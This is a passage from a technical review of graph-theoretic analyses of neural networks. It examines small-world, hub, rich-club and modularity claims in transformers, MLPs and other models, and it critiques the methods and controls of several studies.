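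The residual stream causes the opposite problem. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the weights with which a component writes to the stream by the weights with which any later component reads from it gives a "virtual weight" that links the two directly, however many layers lie between them. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads. If we draw an edge between every two heads in different layers, the graph is the same whether or not the model has been trained. Ignoring direction, 9,504 of the 10,296 pairs of heads are one step apart, and the remaining 792, which share a layer, are two steps apart. The average path length is therefore 1.08. Clustering is 0.92, because most pairs of a head's neighbours are also in different layers from each other. Neither value is unusual, since a random graph of equal density has the same path length and clustering to two decimal places.

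Studies keep only some of these edges, but the smaller graph still inherits structure from the complete one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted the heads, MLP blocks and connections that five Pythia language models need for a copying task. Between 62% and 89% of the edges skipped at least one layer. Ignoring edge direction, average path length was 1.7 to 2.2 and clustering was 0.54 to 0.71. These figures are not evidence that training produced a small world, because the complete graph already had short paths and many triangles, and the paper gives no values for random graphs.

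Another way to draw the graph is to make the residual stream a node and connect every component to it. GPT-2 Small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so the stream has 156 edges and each component has one. Every route between two components runs through the stream, which gives it the highest betweenness a node can have. This result comes only from how the graph is drawn, so the comparison has to be among the other nodes.

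Edge direction also affects path length. Signals move only forward through the layers in a single pass, so at most 9,504 (46%) of the 20,592 ordered pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small have a route from the first head to the second. The remaining pairs have no route, which makes the average directed path length infinite. Many researchers therefore ignore direction, but the resulting paths can include steps that no signal could take. For example, two heads in the same layer are then two steps apart only because both can send to the same later head or read from the same earlier one.

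During text generation, late layers can influence early ones through the token the model has just produced. This route is narrow, since GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens and each choice carries less than 16 bits. If a researcher adds it to the graph as an ordinary edge from the last layer to the first, nearly every component can reach every other, again because of how the graph is drawn.

The lack of loops limits what the network can do. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that the depth of a feedforward model limits how long it can keep track of a changing state, and that the state becomes harder to use as it moves into deeper layers. The paper also shows how to redraw a recurrent network of three neurons as a feedforward one, with a copy of each neuron for every time step. The redrawn graph has no loops but computes the same thing. The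 absence of loops in a graph therefore proves little unless we know whether its nodes are physical units or units at particular time steps.

Because so much structure exists before training, an untrained copy of the network is a useful control alongside random graphs. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) tested small networks that sort points into four quadrants. An ordinary edge joins only two nodes and can miss an effect that needs several neurons at once, so the study suppressed neurons in groups and recorded which other neurons changed. The trained networks had elaborate structures of this kind, with up to five neurons in one relation, but some untrained networks had elaborate structures too. In one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained structures were larger than the trained structure for the same quadrant.

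### Deciding which edges to keep

Most of these graphs begin with a number for every pair of nodes, and keeping all of them would give a complete graph. A fixed cut-off can remove the weaker edges, for example by keeping only those above 0.8, but if one layer's values are higher overall than another's, its graph will have more edges, shorter paths and probably more clustering, even if the pattern of connections is the same.

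Fixing the graph's density prevents differences in the number of edges from explaining differences in path length. Huang and colleagues do this by ranking all pairs of heads by similarity and keeping the same top fraction in every model. However, a network with no meaningful similarities still gets the same fraction of possible edges, and some of those will be noise.

Backbone methods judge each edge against the other edges at the same node. The disparity filter, a common one, asks how likely a node with kᵢ edges would be to have an edge at least as strong as wᵢⱼ if it divided its total strength sᵢ at random:

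αᵢⱼ = (1 − wᵢⱼ/sᵢ)^(kᵢ − 1)

For a node with ten edges, the filter keeps an edge that carries half the node's strength (α = 0.5⁹, or 0.002) and removes one that carries a tenth (α = 0.39). It keeps the important edges of weakly connected nodes, which a fixed cut-off would delete. It is less suitable for finding a core, because if a hub spreads its strength evenly over a thousand partners, no edge stands out. The usual rule keeps an edge if it passes the test at either end, which preserves some of that hub's connections.

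All three methods assume that a larger number means a more important connection, which is often false for virtual weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic took a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights and multiplied out its connections into 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output favoured the continuation "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Weights like this exist because many connections share the model's narrow residual stream. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. When the researchers ranked the weights by their effect on the model's predictions, they could delete the bottom 70% and increase prediction error by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits). A graph of the largest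 weights would have included some of these deletable weights and left out smaller ones that matter.

A connection can also be strong but confined to a small part of the stream. *Talking Heads* describes two language models whose layers communicate through low-rank subspaces, each using only a few of the stream's dimensions. A weight measure that averages over the whole stream could easily miss such a connection.

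The search procedure affects the edge count too. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) traced connections between sparse features in a model of gene activity. Thirty selected features averaged 1,737 edges each, but the average was 343 when the tracing covered 4,065 features. The selection may have favoured well-connected features, but the larger run also used 20 cells per feature instead of 200 and followed effects through three later layers instead of twelve. It is therefore unknown how much of the drop is due to the selection.

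No threshold is correct in general, so it is best to report results over a range of densities, with the random-graph values at each. A hub that appears at only one density is probably an artifact of the threshold.

### Six degrees of separation between tokens

*Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) combines several of these problems. It claims to prove that the deep layers of language models organise text into small-world networks. The nodes are the tokens of a Wikipedia passage 150 to 300 tokens long. Two tokens have an edge if the cosine similarity of their hidden states (residual-stream vectors at a given layer) is above a cut-off. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

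In each of 1,000 passages, a separate language model picked the two words least similar in meaning, and Sayeedi counted the steps between them. In layer 2 of both models he tested, almost no pair had a route between its two words. The first three columns below come from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column is a minimum for the efficiency of the chosen pairs, calculated from the other figures.

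| Cut-off | Pairs with a route | Average steps, connected pairs only | Efficiency (average inverse distance), all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 2.0% | 6.00 | at least 0.003 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 4.93 | at least 0.015 |
| 0.79 | 15.5% | 4.42 | at least 0.035 |
| 0.77 | 30.0% | 4.40 | at least 0.068 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 4.34 | at least 0.112 |

The table shows a steady increase in connectivity, whereas Sayeedi describes a phase transition at 0.81, where the layer suddenly becomes connected. At 0.81, more than nine in ten pairs still have no route between them, and even at 0.75 the typical pair has none. The "six degrees" claim depends on leaving these pairs out of the average.

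Leaving unconnected pairs out of the average path length favours short paths, because a route exists only if every one of its links clears the cut-off. If each link has an even chance of doing so, a two-step route remains one time in four and a six-step route one time in 64. The average can even rise as more pairs become connected. Suppose one pair in ten has a three-step route and the rest have none, so the average is 3. If a lower cut-off gives five more of the ten pairs seven-step routes, the average rises to 6.3. In Sayeedi's results, the average barely changes as the cut-off falls from 0.81 to 0.75, while the share of connected pairs increases more than sixfold. Efficiency, which Huang and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

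Short paths alone wouldn't make the graph a small world in any case. Sayeedi's own definition also requires high clustering, but he doesn't report a clustering coefficient or compare the paths with those in random graphs. By the usual approximation, a random graph of 225 nodes with three edges each has an average path of about 4.9 steps, so a path under six steps isn't unusual. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) shows why both clustering and path length are needed. It compares a reasoning model with its base model and finds that the reasoning model's graphs had more clustering and a higher small-world index, but longer paths.

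The study also has no control for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to point in roughly the same direction whatever the tokens mean. If every vector is the sum of a part common to all tokens and an individual part at right angles to it, and the individual parts are unrelated, the common part needs to be only 2.1 times as long as the individual part for any two tokens to have a cosine similarity above 0.81. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) gives two simple checks for each layer. One is the mean cosine of randomly paired vectors. The other is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors:

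MNR = ‖(1/M) Σᵢ hᵢ‖ / ((1/M) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖)

A value near 1 on either check means that one shared direction dominates.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs in 21 language models. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers examined, with the larger Qwen3-8B at the top of the range. The average in Sayeedi's layer must have been lower, because otherwise nearly all his pairs would have been connected at 0.81. But vectors could become generally more alike between layer 2 and layer 24, and that alone would produce the contrast he attributes to abstract reasoning. Subtracting the layer's average vector before comparing tokens, or using the same graph density in both layers, would help separate the two explanations. Linking each token to its nearest neighbours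 may be safer still, because a nearest-neighbour measure that Holmström and colleagues tested changed by only 0.003 on average when they subtracted the mean.

Some of Sayeedi's numbers also conflict. He states twice that the two words had to be at least 20 tokens apart, but the caption of his main table gives a minimum of 200, and the text gives an average of 246. With the 20-token minimum in the described procedure, pairs chosen without regard to position would be only about 113 tokens apart on average even in a 300-token passage, so the claim that the model bridges more than 200 tokens is doubtful. More seriously, the main table gives 7.5% connected pairs and 4.93 steps, while a second table gives 92.4% and 3.42 steps for the same model, layer and cut-off. The second table's figures are identical to those he reports for a different experiment, on whether answers agree with a source document.

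That experiment may have some practical value. Sayeedi found far fewer routes between the source and the answer when the model made something up. A classifier based on the routes scored 0.89 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. He compared the classifier with word overlap and the model's own confidence, but not with cosine similarity between the source and the answer, which might do as well without any graph.

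## Clustering, path length and hubs in weight graphs

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) introduced relational graphs, which can contain triangles even though the network is layered. It reported that networks with a certain clustering coefficient (C) and path length (L) make fewer errors, within limits. Because the researchers chose the graphs and built networks on them, the result does not show that such a structure arises in weights that are free to take any form.

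### The relational graph

Suppose every hidden layer has n neurons, numbered from 1 to n. Neuron i of one layer and neuron i of the next become a single node i. An edge between i and j means that each can send its value to the other between layers. A layer is then one round of message exchange, in which node i computes

xᵢ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = σ( Σⱼ∈N(i) wᵢⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ xⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ )

Here r counts the rounds, N(i) is node i and its neighbours, and σ is the nonlinear function. The graph is the same in every round, but the weights differ. If every pair of nodes has an edge, each round is an ordinary fully connected layer. The weights between i and j are zero in every layer if no edge joins them. Triangles are now possible because three nodes can all exchange messages in the same round.

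A node can also represent several neurons. In a 64-node graph of a layer with 512 neurons, each node represents eight neurons and each edge represents a block of weights. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a node represents a group of channels. The same graph can therefore define the connections in very different networks.

### Testing 3,942 graphs

Jiaxuan You and colleagues generated 2.7 million graphs of 64 nodes with a more flexible version of the Watts–Strogatz method and selected 3,942 that covered the available range of C and L. They turned each graph into a 5-layer MLP and trained it five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The baseline was the complete graph, with 512 neurons per hidden layer. A sparser graph needs fewer multiplications, so they widened its layers until its total computation was within 0.5% of the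 baseline's. Training on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, takes far more computation. On ImageNet, they tested 52 of the graphs in larger image networks and 48 smaller graphs in a network too narrow for 64 nodes.

The best graph had 1.4 percentage points less error than the complete graph on CIFAR-10 (1.3 according to the listed error rates) and 0.5 to 1.2 points less on ImageNet. The good graphs also had similar clustering (C) and path length (L). You et al. sorted the graphs into 52 bins by C and L, found the bin with the lowest average error, and drew a rectangle around all the bins that were not significantly worse. For the MLP, the rectangle covered C from 0.10 to 0.50 and L from 1.82 to 2.75. A smaller region, with C from 0.43 to 0.50 and L from 1.82 to 2.28, worked well in all the main architectures.

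They also built MLPs on maps of animal brains:

| Graph | L | C | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34% |
| Cat cortex | 1.81 | 0.55 | 33.01% |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1.73 | 0.53 | 32.78% |
| Macaque whole cortex | 2.38 | 0.46 | 32.77% |
| Region shared by all architectures | 1.82–2.28 | 0.43–0.50 | 32.50% |
| Best graph | 2.48 | 0.45 | 32.05% |

You and colleagues emphasise how closely the best graph resembles a real cortex, but C and L leave much of the difference in error unexplained. In the table, the best graph and the whole macaque cortex have nearly the same C and L, yet their errors differ by 0.72 points, more than the 0.57 points between the macaque and the complete graph. Choosing the best of 3,942 graphs also exaggerates the benefit, because the winner's low error is partly luck. The shared region's advantage of 0.84 points is probably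 a fairer estimate.

### Small worlds or sparse graphs?

A network can fall in the MLP's favoured region without being a small world. A random graph of 64 nodes with 13% to 20% of the possible edges has a C of 0.13 to 0.20 and an L of roughly 1.9 to 2.2, well inside that region. Graphs in the region shared by all architectures have a combination of clustering and path length that chance doesn't produce, since a random graph with a C of 0.43 has an L of only about 1.57. Short paths alone can't explain the sparse networks' advantage, because the complete graph has the shortest paths possible. The sparse networks also had more neurons than the complete one, because the budget was equal, and some of their advantage may come from that extra width.

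The result also depends on depth. Much the same graphs did best in networks with seven layers as in those with five, but with three layers the ranking reversed. You and colleagues left the input and output layers fully connected, so a 3-layer network has only one round of exchange over the graph, which may be too few for a sparse graph to spread information. With 11 layers, they found no best-performing region. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did best with a nearly complete graph, but when they cut its width from 64 channels to 16, sparse graphs did best again. They suspect that an imposed graph matters little when a network has plenty of capacity for its task, although on ImageNet the sparse graphs kept their advantage in larger networks.

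Rewired rings have fairly even degrees, so these experiments don't test the effect of hubs. Arya and Lee (2025), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, added graphs with hubs and graphs with communities, again using a 5-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, with 128 nodes. All of their graphs with hubs beat the complete graph, though the worst did so by only 0.03 points. The best were sparse and had the most even degrees, so graphs with hubs tended to do better the more they resembled an ordinary random graph. Arya and Lee attribute much of the benefit of sparse graphs to having fewer weights, which reduces overfitting. That can't fully explain You and colleagues' result, because they widened the layers of their sparse networks to make up for the missing weights.

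Communities helped only when they were barely separate. Arya and Lee varied the share of each node's edges that led outside its community while keeping the total number of edges fixed. Errors fell as this share rose, with a rank correlation of about −0.9 for eight communities. The best graphs had a modularity near or below zero, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's emphasis on the benefits of community structure.

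Arya and Lee also report that the advantage of their graphs reversed in 8-layer networks, all of which did worse than the complete graph. However, the baseline in that comparison has the same 33.28% error as their 5-layer complete graph, so the deeper networks may have been worse whatever their wiring. Arya and Lee cite an 8-layer failure in You and colleagues' paper as support, but that failure was in convolutional networks, not MLPs.

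Other researchers have deliberately built a core into their networks. *CP-CNN* (2023) gives convolutional networks a graph with a densely linked core and a sparse periphery, and *Core-Periphery Principle Guided Redesign of Self-Attention in Transformers* (2023) does the same for attention. Experiments on such networks can test whether a core is useful, but not whether training would create one.

### Vision transformers

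A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2022) used the patches as nodes and the attention between them as edges. Attention normally depends on the image, so to get a graph from the weights alone, they computed attention only from the learned vectors that encode each patch's position. They then multiplied the graphs of all layers together to get one graph per model.

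They did this for 21 pretrained models from five families, some of which mix patches without attention. They trained a new final layer for each model on three sets of images, keeping the rest of the model fixed. On two of the sets, accuracy was highest for models with C between 0.839 and 0.842 and L between 1.256 and 1.307. These values are far from the region that You and colleagues found, and they describe a very dense graph. Two nodes without an edge between them are at least two steps apart, so L can't be lower than 2 minus the density. If Chen and colleagues counted steps in the usual way, at least 69% of the possible edges were present, and clustering was at most about 1.2 times that of an equally dense random graph.

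The models also differed in size, design and training data, any of which could affect both accuracy and the graph. In the MetaFormer family, each patch averages its neighbours by design, so the graph's structure isn't learned. Chen and colleagues trained one small transformer from scratch and found that C and L followed its accuracy after the first 25 epochs (passes through the training data). Many quantities change steadily during training, so this is weak evidence that the graph's structure improves accuracy.

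Their comparison with brains shows how raw values of C and L can mislead. The vision transformers were closest to rats, cats and macaques, and the MLPs and convolutional networks were closest to worms, whereas You et al. had matched their best MLP to a macaque. Both matches can be correct, because C and L depend on a brain map's density and number of regions, which vary between maps of the same species.

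### What training does to the weights

You et al. also trained a fully connected 5-layer MLP on CIFAR-10 without imposing a graph structure on it. They divided its neurons into 64 nodes, combined the weights between each pair of nodes across all hidden layers and in both directions into a single edge value, and kept the edges above a threshold. Before training, the graph resembled a random graph. After training, it was closer to the favoured region at various thresholds but had not reached it.

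The shift is hard to interpret because the numbering of neurons in a fully connected network is arbitrary. Renumbering a hidden layer, moving the weights along with the neurons, leaves the network's function unchanged but groups different neurons into each node, which changes the relational graph. However the neurons are numbered, some have larger weights than others. Nodes containing these neurons keep more edges above the threshold, many of them to each other, which raises clustering even if the weights aren't organised in any other way. A comparison with degree-preserving random graphs would show how much of the shift remains after accounting for this.

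Training does make neurons less equal in strength, the sum of a neuron's signed weights. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) measured this in a network with three hidden layers that learned to model handwritten digits. Strengths followed a bell curve before training. Afterwards most were negative, but some layers had a long tail of positive values reaching 30 or 40. The neurons in this tail are candidates for hubs, but strength is a poor way to identify hubs. As *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (2024) notes, positive and negative weights can cancel, so a neuron with one weight of +5 and another of −5 has a strength of zero. Summing absolute values avoids this.

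*Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2021) examined a much larger sample of 4,000 networks, trained from different starting weights on four image benchmarks. *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks* (2021) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that the measured properties of these networks correlated strongly with their accuracy. This correlation could help predict which networks will perform well, but it doesn't establish that their hubs exchange information.

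Hubs are easier to see when the network is sparse and training can change the wiring. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (2017) starts with a random sparse graph, then repeatedly deletes weak connections and adds the same number at random. In the larger networks, the hidden neurons' degrees became scale-free, meaning a few neurons had very many connections and most had few. Some smaller networks never developed this pattern. Since the new connections were placed at random, the hubs must have resulted from which connections survived.

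It is less clear that the resulting wiring matters much. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of 1,000 neurons and only 1% of the possible connections in those layers. They compared regrowing connections at random with regrowing them where the existing wiring made them most likely. The second method sped up learning, but final accuracy was practically the same on three of four image sets and only slightly higher on the fourth. Deleting the strongest 1% to 5% of connections ruined the networks, while deleting the weakest 80% often lowered accuracy only a little. They chose which connections to delete by weight, not by whether they led to a hub, so the experiment doesn't test damage to hubs.

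Starting with hubs doesn't seem to help either. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025), in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs*, report that small-world starting graphs generally do better than scale-free ones when the wiring can change during training. Their method starts from a third kind of graph, in which neurons connect mainly to nearby inputs. With 30% of the connections, a model trained this way outperformed a fully connected LLaMA-family language model with about a billion parameters. This suggests that sparse wiring is practical for language models, but it doesn't support building in hubs.

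### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed claims about hubs in a language model's weights. It describes BDH, an unusual model developed at the company Pathway that performs about as well as GPT-2-type transformers with the same number of parameters (10 million to 1 billion). All of BDH's layers use the same neurons and weights, so a graph of its neurons can contain triangles and loops without being regrouped into a relational graph.

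In BDH, one matrix, E, compresses the neurons' activity into a short list of numbers, and another, D, expands the list again. Their product, G = DE, gives the strength of the connection between every two neurons, so BDH doesn't store a separate weight for each pair. Kosowski and colleagues trained a model with 24 million parameters and 32,768 neurons, whose activity E compresses into 256 numbers. This compression creates noise, so they expected most entries of G to be noise and the real connections to be in a long tail of large positive values.

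Kosowski and colleagues analysed the neurons in four groups of 8,192. In the group they present as representative, the tail separated from the noise at about 1.2, and 46,820 connections exceeded that value. That is 0.07% of all possible connections, or fewer than six per neuron in each direction. The number of connections per neuron varied widely and roughly followed a power law, with different distributions for incoming and outgoing connections. They don't report whether the same neurons are hubs in both directions, as a connective core would require.

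The evidence for modules is stronger. When Kosowski and colleagues lowered the threshold until the graph had more than a million connections, its modularity hardly changed, while that of random graphs and of products of random matrices dropped to zero. The random products are a particularly good control because they have the same compressed form as G but are untrained. The strong inhibitory (negative) connections, analysed separately, were also highly modular.

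It is much less certain that the graph has a core. Kosowski and colleagues see hints of a core and a periphery in a drawing of the graph, but they do not measure this structure. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) repeats the description for a graph with the same 8,192 neurons and 46,820 connections, so it adds no independent evidence. The drawing and the degree counts cover only large positive connections, and one in four of the encoder's submatrices had no tail of such values. Pathway says that the structure emerged without being enforced, but also that the model was designed to develop it. These results do not show whether ordinary transformers develop anything similar.

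Uneven degrees do occur in graphs built from the weights of current transformers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) links tokens in a model's vocabulary when their learned vectors are close enough. The degree distribution was heavy-tailed in every model tested, including gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B. However, the linked tokens formed many small clusters instead of one large connected graph. A hub in one cluster has no path to most other clusters, so these graphs have nothing like a connective core.

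### No rich-club measurements

The second test for a connective core is whether the hubs connect to each other more than their degrees would predict. The rich-club coefficient measures this directly, but no study appears to have published one for the weights of a conventionally trained network.

BDH would be the easiest place to start because its graph is already sparse and allows edges between any two neurons. Comparing it with degree-preserving random graphs would be essential, because neurons with many connections often link to each other by chance. Suppose one neuron had 200 outgoing connections and another had 200 incoming ones. In such a random graph with 46,820 connections, the expected number of connections from the first to the second would be about 200 × 200 / 46,820, or 0.85. Roughly half of such pairs would be linked by chance alone, compared with 0.07% of pairs in the whole graph,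 so a drawing would show a dense core even if training had done nothing to join these neurons.

In a fully connected layer, a rich-club test would have to use the weights. *A Unifying Framework for Measuring Weighted Rich Clubs* (2014) shows that the choice of random control determines whether such a test detects extra connections among the hubs or unusually strong connections. For a layered network, a reasonable version would add up the absolute weights between the strongest neurons of adjacent layers and compare the total with that of networks whose weights are shuffled while preserving each neuron's incoming and outgoing strength.

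## Modules in trained networks

A connective core joins modules, so a network without modules cannot have one. The word "module" has two meanings. A structural module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Researchers look for these in the weights, without running the network. A functional module is a group of units that the same tasks depend on. Researchers look for these by running the network on different tasks and measuring which units matter for each.

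A network can have functional modules without structural ones. Suppose one task uses the first four nodes of the eight-node graph and another uses the other four. The tasks share no nodes, so they are completely separate functionally. Adding the 15 missing edges between the groups would not change this, but would lower Q from 0.42 to −0.07. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which calculates Q from similarities between units, warns that modularity in graph theory differs from what engineers mean by a modular system.

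### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules in image classifiers. Their graph has a node for each neuron (or each channel, in convolutional networks), and the strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight. They scored each division into k groups by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

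Here W(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the edges leaving group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its nodes' strengths. In the eight-node graph, each group has one edge leaving it and a volume of 13, so the n-cut is 2/13, or 0.15. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, which is 7.7% in this graph.

A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds a good division in three steps:

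1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the nodes' strengths on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
3. Treat each neuron's k numbers as its position in space, and group neurons that are close together.

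They set k to 12. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, or 100 times for networks trained on ImageNet, and clustered every shuffled copy. The table gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, calculated from their n-cuts. "Pruned" networks had lost 90% of their weights by the end of training. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

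| Network | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| MLP, handwritten digits, dropout and pruned | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Both MLPs were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies in every training run, but the small convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 network were less clusterable than their shuffled copies. All six ImageNet networks tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, although ResNet-50's margin was only half a percentage point. ResNet-50's groups look well separated mainly because of its architecture and mix of weights, which its shuffled copies share. The modules are weak even in the pruned MLP, where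 about 70% of a typical group's edge weight leads out of the group.

The shuffle also changes each neuron's strength, so it is a less strict control than degree-preserving rewiring. Filan and colleagues partly addressed this with a second shuffle of the pruned MLPs that moved only the non-zero weights and so preserved each neuron's number of connections. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled ones.

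Modules seem to develop with learning. MLPs that failed to learn random labels for 60,000 random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When the set was cut to 3,000 images and training ran longer without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

Whether the groups have different functions is less clear. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks given the same digit twice. This would fit with separate groups processing the two halves of the image. But mixing digits with pictures of lines to be counted did not produce the extra clustering that Filan and colleagues expected if the network had a separate region for each type of image.

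### Communities of attention heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended the search for structural modules to language models. For each pair of components, Wang calculated a coupling coefficient, which is the size of the virtual weight between them divided by the sizes of their own matrices:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The earlier component writes to the residual stream with the matrix W, and the later one reads from it with the matrix R. If W and R were randomly oriented, C² would average 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. Before training, 2–3% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above this average, and as many lie that far below it. After training, 70–89% of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above or below it, depending on the model.

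In GPT-2 Small, one head can influence another's queries, keys or values, so each of the 9,504 pairs has three possible edges, for a total of 28,512. Wang kept the 1,051 edges that were exceptionally strong for their type and for the number of layers they spanned. A search for the division with the highest Q found five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

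A search for communities finds them in random graphs too, so ablation gives better evidence. Wang fixed the outputs of all 30 heads in one community at their average values and gave the model random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model lost 94.7% of the benefit it normally gets from the repetition, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community Wang found from the weights also contains other heads that contribute to copying. Wang chose this community because its function was already known and did not ablate the other four. The experiment therefore does not show that each community has its own function.

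Shared activity among attention heads is weaker evidence of a functional module. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that attended to the same inputs, then ablated one group at a time. In two ordinary models with about a billion parameters, ablating these groups generally did more damage than ablating random ones, but in a mixture-of-experts model, ablating them improved the predictions. The positive result for one of the ordinary models, OLMo 1B, is also weak because the model answered only 1% of the test items correctly before any ablation.

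### Han and colleagues: 46 tasks in four domains

The most extensive evidence for functional modules in language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Many of these tasks have never been used in brain-imaging studies, so some of the assignments of tasks to domains are informed guesses. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

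Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. One prompt might ask for 86 + 15 and the other for 86 + 16, or a person might win a competition in one and lose it in the other. Han and colleagues kept only pairs that the model got right both times. They then scored every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × ∂m/∂zᵢ

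Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the changed detail and its response affects the answer. For each task, the researchers summed the scores over all pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

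They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means two tasks share roughly 23% of their selected neurons if they belong to the same domain and 6% if they don't. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains (an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

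The separation is much weaker outside the top-ranked neurons. The table below gives overlaps averaged over the six models and accuracy losses from an ablation of Qwen2.5-32B. The column for random sets is calculated by assuming that every neuron is equally likely to be selected.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Overlap of random sets | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
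|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance explains little of the 10.2% in the last row. At every threshold, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than random sets would, partly because important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers. The four domains therefore appear to have small specialised groups of neurons within a larger population that many tasks use.

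For the ablation, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on another, giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered prompt. Across the six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. About two thirds of the same-domain pairs are in formal reasoning, which had the largest loss, so the overall average flatters the other domains:

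| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

These losses also overstate how much the model depends on the neurons, because the substituted activations push it towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average activation in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss was 1.8 points rather than 14.9 within physical reasoning, and 8.0 rather than 32.9 within formal reasoning. Losses in other domains were about 0.6 points, so the damage was still selective, but the model performed fairly well without its "physics neurons".

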